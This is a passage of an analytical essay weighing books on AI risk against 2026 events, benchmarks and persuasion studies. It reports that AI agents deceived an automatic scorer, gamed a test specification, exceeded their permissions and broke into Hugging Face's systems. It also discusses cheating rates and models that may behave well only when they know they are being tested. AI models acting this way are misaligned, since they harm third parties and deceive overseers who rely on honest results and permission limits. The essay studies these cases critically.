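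Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), called this "exactly what has been predicted". He has a good case on instrumental convergence. The agents had a harmless goal, passing a test, yet it led them to seek access, allies and information, and Mowshowitz counts gaining general knowledge and capability as a clear secondary motive. The evidence for self-preservation is less clear. Some agents, a bit like Pinker's bee that dies for its colony, took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, so that the others would learn something.

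The attack is much weaker evidence of a treacherous turn, because the agents don't seem to have been hiding a goal of their own. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, or at least a high score on it. They deceived an automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid human attention. They also attacked long before they could have defeated anyone who resisted, whereas Bostrom's AI would have waited until it could. The attack was specification gaming by a large group, which is still dangerous.

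It also supports Garfinkel's guess that AI systems would lie badly before they could lie well, so people would have warning. But investigators see only deception that somebody has caught. A system better at waiting would not have appeared in the transcripts, so the attack can't show that no such system exists.

The behaviour was harmful, but the teamwork and persistence in it are not very surprising, because OpenAI had been training a model for both. Most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the message board. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and the word does suggest a rebellion, when the agents were mostly trying to pass an exam.

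The investigation also covered only about a week and left out the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. They used other OpenAI models to read many of the transcripts, and those models tended to excuse the agents' behavior.

Even so, the findings surprised people who knew the subject well. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, says she had expected a few separate escapes, or a test that somebody had designed for groups of agents. She calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The economist Joshua Gans had sided with the optimists since Bostrom's book and wanted to wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that the evidence has come.

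### Low cheating rates and "low" risk

Some results from 2026 did not support the alarmed books' claims. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December it showed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

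The cheating rates vary widely, and the lowest is close to zero. Current methods therefore don't always produce models that cheat, and what developers do probably makes a large difference. The rates are evidence against the view that training can't improve behaviour at all. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce good behaviour in tests whatever the model's goals are.

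A low rate of cheating can also be too high when there are many agents. At 0.8%, about ten of 1,200 agents would cheat if each did one task, and the summer's events suggest that a few agents can draw in others.

It is also not quite clear what a low rate means. Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer ones behaved better. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or aware that they were being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says of alignment tests in general that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. People deciding whether to release a model now face this difficulty in practice, which Bostrom described in 2014.

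METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) concluded that the company was probably right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. This counts against the claim that existing models could already take over. But the reviewers' main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They call the review relatively lightweight. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

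METR had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, partly for the same reason. That reason gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

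Bostrom and Yudkowsky never claimed that weak systems would kill everyone, so a finding that current systems are too weak to do it can't refute them. The more useful question is how much warning people would get before systems became strong enough. Progress has mostly been steady so far, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

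### Why nobody can mark extinction yet

Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence for or against Ord's estimate. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, the chance of a catastrophe in the first six years would be about 0.6%, so someone who accepted Ord's figure would have expected to see 2026 almost as confidently as someone who thought the risk was zero. Yudkowsky and Soares only make a claim about what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence, so events before then can't disprove it.

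If somebody builds the machine and the claim is true, nobody will survive to record that it was correct. A table like the one above can therefore list a forecast of extinction only as failed or untested, which makes alarmed authors look worse than they may deserve. They are also hard to prove wrong, because each year without a catastrophe is compatible with what they predicted.

Some parts of the argument could be tested earlier. If researchers caught a capable AI behaving well only while it lacked the power to do otherwise, that would strongly support Bostrom. An AI that had many real chances to disable the people supervising it and never took one could be evidence against him, but only if researchers knew that it didn't suspect a test. So far they have no reliable way to find out.

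## How the reassuring books' claims compare with events

An author can reassure readers about superintelligence by arguing that nobody can build it, that nobody will build it soon, or that it wouldn't be dangerous. Events have undermined several claims about what machines can't do, but they are much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. In the table, "untested" has the same meaning as before.

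| Claim | Kind of claim | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is mathematically impossible (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) | Not possible | No machine has the full range of human abilities, but the gap has shrunk | Not refuted |
| Deep learning won't get machines to read with understanding (Marcus and Davis, 2019) | Not soon | Chatbots can answer the book's own test questions | Failed |
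| Machines lack the guesswork that discovery needs (Larson, 2021) | Not soon | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Failed in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| Forecasts of imminent human-level AI are wrong (Mitchell, 2018) | Not soon | Eight years later, nobody has built it | Right so far |
| AI's largest economic effects will take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Not soon | Fewer openings for some young workers, no broad loss of jobs | Untested |
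| A clever machine would know what people meant (Pinker, 2018) | Not dangerous | Agents understand instructions and sometimes defeat their purpose anyway | True, but no protection |
| Machines have no drive to dominate unless someone builds it in (Pinker, 2018) | Not dangerous | Agents have broken into computers to pass a test | Partly supported |
| "AI" is hype (Bender and Hanna, 2025) | Not possible | The abilities are real, and investors may still have overpaid | Failed for abilities, open for share prices |
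| Companies release chatbots carelessly and people get hurt (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) | Present harm | Nine US states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT | Supported |

### Tests of reading and abstraction

Marcus and Davis gave their readers specific tests. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, they call computers "functionally illiterate" and predict that deep learning "is not going to solve this problem". In November 2018 they asked a leading model four questions about the lost pocketbook in *Farmer Boy*. It answered two correctly, but when asked who had found the pocketbook, it named the man who had lost it. They got much the same result when they tried again in August 2019, and Google Translate was still translating the French for "I eat an avocado for lunch" as "I eat a lawyer for lunch".

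The four questions aren't a formal benchmark, so there is no official date when machines passed them, but any leading chatbot of 2026 can answer them, though its training data may include the book. Marcus and Davis also wanted machines that could gather facts from different parts of a long text. Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding passages in documents of up to a million tokens, or word fragments. Marcus and Davis had said that the problem was solvable, but they were wrong about the method.

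Larson's examples were already out of date when he used them. In November 2021 he told a conference that computers couldn't work out what "they" refers to in a sentence, according to Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021). Machines had scored above 90% on the Winograd pronoun test two years earlier.

Still, some sceptics had predicted that passing the Winograd test would prove little. Kocijan and colleagues reprint an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent to Davis in February 2011, before any machine had come close. Hofstadter expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. He wrote this eight years before machines passed the test, so he was not raising his standard in response to their success.

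Mitchell favoured tests of abstraction, such as Bongard problems. Each problem shows six drawings on one side and six on the other, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them, for example triangles against quadrilaterals. Neural networks failed dramatically at these, according to a summary of her 2019 book by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an old model, solved 44 of 99 problems. People average 47, and the best five averaged about 63. The model sorted the drawings equally well when the researchers swapped the two sides, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the answers.

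Her other test uses letter strings. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*. To check that a model isn't repeating something it has read, researchers shuffle the alphabet and ask again. People did better on average than every GPT model tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). But *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) found that GPT-4 reached roughly human level once it could run code to count positions in the new alphabet. If that is right, GPT-4 had trouble with counting rather than analogy.

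| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Help beyond the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd pronouns | Near chance (2016) | 90.1% (November 2019) | None |
| Bongard problems (people: 47 of 99) | GPT-4o: 24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44, or 51 with help | None for 44; short programs for 51 |
| Letter strings, shuffled alphabet | GPT-4 alone: clearly below people | GPT-4 with code: about human level (2024) | Running code to count |
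| ARC-AGI-3 games | Under 1% at launch (2026) | 99.9% (September 2026), 100% (November 2026) | A system for keeping earlier reasoning |

The last row is the hardest for the critics to explain. Mitchell (2020) reports in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that one participant at a workshop she helped to organise said that "in any set challenge there are likely to be cheap tricks". Others proposed replacing each test before anybody could learn to game it. The ARC Prize Foundation has done roughly that with its ARC-AGI puzzles, now in their third version. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into an unfamiliar game with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim.

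Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later, and almost 100% for GPT-6 in early September. The foundation had expected machines to still need many more moves than people even after they could finish the test's games. But Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

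Mitchell (2021) wrote in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that no AI was "anywhere close" to humanlike abstraction, and she was probably right at the time. Five years later, her claim would need considerable qualification. Progress on the games would not fully refute it, however, because they follow fixed rules and have definite endings. The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

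### Was it plain deep learning?

How wrong these writers were depends on whether the successful systems rely on more than deep learning. Marcus wrote in the 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence. He could fairly say he was right if the successful systems depend on search, logic or other tools added to deep learning.

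Some of the evidence favours him. In March 2026, language models that answer immediately were still doing poorly on the first ARC test, from 2019. Scores rose when companies trained models to work through a problem before answering, so making the networks bigger wasn't enough. Tools also help. Langenfeld and colleagues raised Claude's Bongard score from 44 to 51 by having it also write small programs to test possible rules. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in a contest for open-source entries to a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python code.

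But in both cases the neural network wrote the programs. Marcus and Davis thought deep learning had no direct way to handle structure, such as how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for the objects in each game and the order of its moves. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with an adapter that also kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long sessions. Neither feature is a logic engine. In a separate trial with a code interpreter, Astra wrote its own maze solver and then a program to predict where the guards would walk.

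Marcus was right that symbols and explicit rules are useful, but he underestimated how well a network could learn to produce them. His prediction is also rather easy to satisfy, because nearly every working system contains something besides a neural network. Testing it would require a narrower definition of "other techniques".

### Two proofs

Larson's argument was about discovery, and in 2026 machines made discoveries in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite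 speeds under the standard equations for a moving fluid.

Both results are written in Lean, a program that uses the old, rule-based kind of computing to check every step of a proof. The check matters because a language model's argument can sound right and be wrong. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can trust AI-generated proofs that Lean has checked. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof after checking it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

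Someone still has to come up with the ideas that Lean checks. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he directed the search, starting in an easier setting and moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He also says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. Larson had described abduction as guessing which of endless possibilities are worth considering. Claude's suggestion looks like an example of abduction, though Claude made it while working with an expert.

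Larson's remark that "Manhattan isn't Atari or Go", quoted in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, is a better defence. A mathematician with Lean can test thousands of guesses quickly, but a detective can't arrest thousands of suspects, and a vaccine takes months to test. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", and fearing that this includes building better AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

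The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge published no paper to explain it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) says the proof still lacks a complete human explanation. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask whether anyone, human or machine, understands why the hypothesis is true, but the proof still contradicts the claim that machines can't discover anything.

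### Confident mistakes

Marcus's complaint that AI makes things up has held up better than his forecasts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

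These rates are shares of the questions a model can't answer, not of all questions. If a user asks 1,000 questions and the model can answer 800 of them, a 59% rate means it gives 118 false answers to the other 200 and admits ignorance 82 times. A 4% rate means it gives 8 false answers, which is a big difference to the user. One company has nearly eliminated guessing on this test, which shows that guessing isn't an unavoidable result of deep learning.

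Mitchell's workshop had listed both knowing what you don't know and active learning among the signs of understanding. Some leading models also did badly at active learning in 2026. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* gave models the rulebook to a card game, encouraged them to take notes, and had them play up to 30 times. It found very little evidence that they learned from playing, and their scores stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found only limited progress in interpreting images, although models were improving quickly at mathematics and programming.

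This uneven pattern is roughly what Kevin Kelly described in 2017. But both results come from models from mid-2026 or earlier, and that summer's ARC scores give reason not to expect any particular weakness to last.

### Machines without drives

Pinker argued that a machine wouldn't want power unless somebody gave it that desire. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 don't refute this, since they were mostly trying to get a good score on OpenAI's test. But they broke into another company's computers to get it, which shows that the absence of a desire for power offers little protection. Pinker's related claim that a clever machine would know what people meant has turned out to be true, but not very helpful.

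Pinker's confidence in engineers has more support. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the GPT-6 Astra model never did. Pinker would expect this, because engineers studied an accident and improved the next model.

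How much the zero result proves depends on the number of trials. A model that oversteps 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without overstepping. OpenAI also designed the test around a known accident, so it is weaker evidence about accidents nobody has foreseen. Behaviour alone also can't show whether a machine has drives of its own, because an agent that wants access for its own sake would act the same until the test ended as one that seeks access only to pass.

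### Jobs and share prices

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, and the labour studies of 2026 fit this fairly well. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement" (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of workers.

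Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, probably caused part of the decline.

It is too early to tell from this evidence whether the change is slow or the beginning of a fast one. If companies stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, both would look like this for the first few years. Mass unemployment has not occurred in the four years since ChatGPT was released, but predictions of it for 2030 could still be right.

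Bender and Hanna's charge of hype covers two claims. The first is that the products can't do what companies say. This is still true of many products, but after the proofs and break-ins of 2026 it is no longer plausible as a general statement. The second is that investors have paid too much for the companies, and the evidence for this is mixed. Xinhua reports in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. But an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026).

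About 93% of Nvidia's sales come from data centres, so they show how much companies are willing to bet on AI but are a poor measure of how useful it is. Cory Doctorow's worry about circular financing also applies, because AI companies can raise money from their suppliers and spend it on those suppliers' chips. But a fall in share prices doesn't show that a technology is useless. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, and people went on shopping online. A crash could slow AI down by making data centres harder to pay for, which would matter for the dates in both kinds of book, but it wouldn't make existing models weaker.

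### Harm to users

The warnings about present harms have held up best. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued it in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

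These are allegations, and a court may reject some of them. They support the critics' general warning better than their specific ones, because the books of 2021 to 2024 dealt mostly with biased software, surveillance, badly paid workers and false information, not with chatbots that feed a user's delusions. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said that companies were releasing generative AI carelessly, and a reader who took that seriously would have been less surprised by the allegations than one who worried only about superintelligence.

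Present harm and loss of control have also become harder to distinguish. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026). An attorney general can treat runaway agents like any other defective product, regardless of which danger the books emphasize.

### What a failed forecast leaves standing

Larson called human-level AI a "scientific unknown" and said it needed a fundamental innovation. The Mind Matters report on his talk misreported this as a claim that computers "will never achieve" it. Readers who also took him to mean "never" may now overcorrect and conclude from AI's successes that it must be dangerous.

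Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy separate objections about timing from objections about possibility. They quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared work on the safety of general AI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". His objection was reasonable while researchers had nothing to study, but it no longer holds because they now have agents that misbehave in ways they can measure. Since Littman was objecting to starting early, this doesn't show that general AI will cause a disaster.

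Readers still have reason to become more worried when a forecast of "not soon" fails. Suppose someone in 2019 gave a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive this century, and a 10% chance that it would be catastrophic if it did. Their overall estimate of the risk was 2%. If they now put the chance of arrival at 80% and keep the 10% estimate, the overall risk is 8%, four times as high.

How much an unexpected advance in AI weakens an author's reassurance depends on what else supported it. Landgrebe and Smith's case for safety would fail if a machine reached human-level general ability, because it rests on that being impossible. Mitchell, Marcus and Davis never promised that advanced AI would be safe. Pinker, like Narayanan and Kapoor, can accept almost any result AI achieves in mathematics, because he relies on people to test machines, limit their power and learn from accidents.

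## Do these arguments change readers' minds?

The record of forecasts can't show how the books affected their readers, because people sometimes reject good arguments and accept bad ones. The direct way to find out would be a trial in which researchers randomly gave several hundred people one of these books and several hundred others an unrelated one. They would ask everybody about AI beforehand, soon afterwards and some months later. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. One difficulty is that a book takes many hours to read and people who dislike it are probably the most likely to give up, so the readers who finished would look more persuaded than the whole group was.

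Late in 2025, MIRI told its donors that it was too early to confidently assess the impact of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. MIRI still needed someone to measure which arguments were working. The closest evidence comes from studies of shorter works, such as essays, videos and a public talk.

### How far people move

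In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 of his readers to take part in an experiment, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous, including a draft of Alexander's own and a long introduction from the popular site Wait But Why. The control was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander hid the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. About 70% said they had finished it.

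Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. People who had read any of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned than the control group, but Alexander couldn't detect a difference between the essays' effects. About two-thirds of the increase remained a month later.

Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument, again on a ten-point scale.

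| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These readers doubted a fast takeoff most. Their next biggest doubt was that human-level AI would arrive this century. They more readily believed that a superintelligence would be hostile and would win. Later authors who tried to argue for the danger without a fast takeoff were therefore dropping the step these readers found hardest to accept.

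The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, showed articles or videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from AI Impacts, reports a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, showed each of them one short argument, and asked again. It surveyed about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. In that round, 20% (about 100 people) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates,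 a gap at least this large between the two groups would still occur about 6% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

Participants in one study heard the argument of a book on the list instead of reading it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event. On average, they put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before and 56.9% after, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for six and stayed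 the same for 54.

In their abstract, Kestin and Soares emphasise the median estimate, which rose from 50% to 70%. The change sounds much bigger by this measure because people chose from seven ranges of probability, and the reported figures are the midpoints of those ranges. Moving from one range to the next was enough to raise the median by 20 points.

| Study | What people saw or heard | Control | Average change |
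|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | A long essay | An essay on another subject | Up 0.5 on a ten-point scale |
| Existential Risk Observatory | An article or video | None | 13.5% to 20.3% |
| AI Impacts | A short argument | An argument about music | Up 1.3 percentage points |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | None | 50.5% to 56.9% |

### Did the arguments do it?

The Existential Risk Observatory's study has a serious weakness because it lacked a control group. People who answer the same question before and after a warning about AI can easily guess which way the researcher hopes they will move, and without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of that guess from the effect of the argument. The Observatory also reports that 40% of people, on average, ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards, or named it for the first time. When it counted how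 many people had raised their estimate of the probability, it grouped those who lowered theirs with those who hadn't changed it, under "no effect". In AI Impacts' main round, nearly as many people moved down as up.

Alexander had a control group, but one commenter objected that readers could tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and might agree a little more to be polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander had foreseen part of this problem and asked only half the readers for a first answer, so that the others had no earlier number to raise. The two halves gave similar results, which suggests that readers weren't raising their answers just to show a change, but they could still have been agreeing out of politeness.

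The figure for the month afterwards has a separate problem, because only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. Those who dropped out may have thought the subject was silly or found it too frightening to return to, so their absence could bias the result in either direction.

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but Kestin and Soares accept that people may have felt some pressure to report a higher number. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that these people had really changed their minds, but people swayed by a good speaker would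 feel more confident too.

As a control, AI Impacts told some people they were about to read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. This argument raised estimates more than two of the real ones did, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Some answers are also hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the music result suggests that much of the change in people's estimates was noise.

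AI Impacts' first round, of only 40 people, had a clearer result. Each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, including the main one, and estimates then went up overall. It didn't assign the two versions at random, so something else may have differed between the rounds, but the counterarguments are the most likely explanation.

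This matters for books because authors choose which objections to mention and then answer them, as Yudkowsky and Soares do at length. Their readers see the answers last, whereas participants in AI Impacts' first round saw the objections last. One commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel its effect or just reverse the result again. A reader who goes on to read Collier's or Kraus's review is in much the same position as the first-round participants, so a study that shows people only the warning probably overstates how worried such a reader will stay.

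The counterarguments are also the closest these four studies come to testing the reassuring books. None of the studies had participants read an essay by an author like Pinker, or by Narayanan and Kapoor, to see whether concern fell.

### Newcomers and experts

At Harvard, the people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
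|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | Up 12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | Up 10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | Up 3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | Down 4 points |

Newcomers may have changed their views because the arguments were new to them, while people who had heard them before had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have got more out of Kestin's counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn about human values from human writing. But 20% of ten experts is two people, too few to show that experts as a group became less worried. In Alexander's experiment, responses rose by 0.8 points among people who knew only a little about the debate, compared with 0.5 for everybody, and he didn't think the difference meant much.

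The Harvard newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, after about an hour of discussion. Whichever side is right, that is a little worrying for anyone who cares about accurate beliefs.

Some alarmed authors think experts who dismiss the danger haven't studied it. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some support to this view. It covered 111 people who work on or study AI, about 10% of those invited, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew less about the idea were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

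The link is weak, though. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Part of the correlation could come from the AI safety researchers who made up about 9% of the sample, since they know the vocabulary from their work and were much more worried than the rest. Concern may also lead to familiarity. Alexander found that his more knowledgeable readers were more concerned, and suggested that people study AI risk because they already think it matters. In the Harvard audience, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk.

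Field also ran an experiment in which participants were randomly assigned to read a passage by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a neutral news article about AI. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the follow-up questions, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A short passage also can't give anyone years of familiarity with the arguments. But if these experts doubted the danger mainly because they didn't know the arguments, a clear summary by a respected colleague should have noticeably changed the views of at least some of them.

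### Which warning, and at what cost?

AI Impacts ranked its arguments by how much they raised people's estimates. The highest-ranked were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for example people using AI to build catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about machines with bad goals ranked lower, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last, which is a problem for the alarmed authors who relied on it after 2023. One commenter suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the "substantial credence" that experts put on human extinction. Participants' first estimates averaged 24%, so the 5% figure probably reassured many of them.

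In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to campaign on AI risk, tested 18 one-sentence messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst overall. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the text it ranks fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

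Trippenbach and colleagues think that people defend themselves against reminders of death, and so may notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it. That is plausible, but the test didn't examine it. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them persuaded people. Each theme was also represented by only three sentences, so a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the average for mental health well down.

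Presenting each argument in one sentence also disadvantages the extinction argument more than the others. Most people can see at once how AI might take their job, but Bostrom needed a long book to explain how it might kill them. The result is useful for designing a leaflet, but it is weaker evidence of how ten hours of reading affects someone.

Critics such as Crawford worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York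 Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't reliably make them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. One result in the second experiment did favour the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

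Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is better evidence than the news counts that Swoboda and colleagues relied on, because it randomly assigned what people saw. It shows that one person can worry about both kinds of harm, at least while taking a survey. It can't show how editors choose front-page stories or how legislators divide their time, which concern the critics at least as much. In every group, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, so the books and headlines of previous years hadn't made extinction the public's main worry about AI.

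### How many people the books reach

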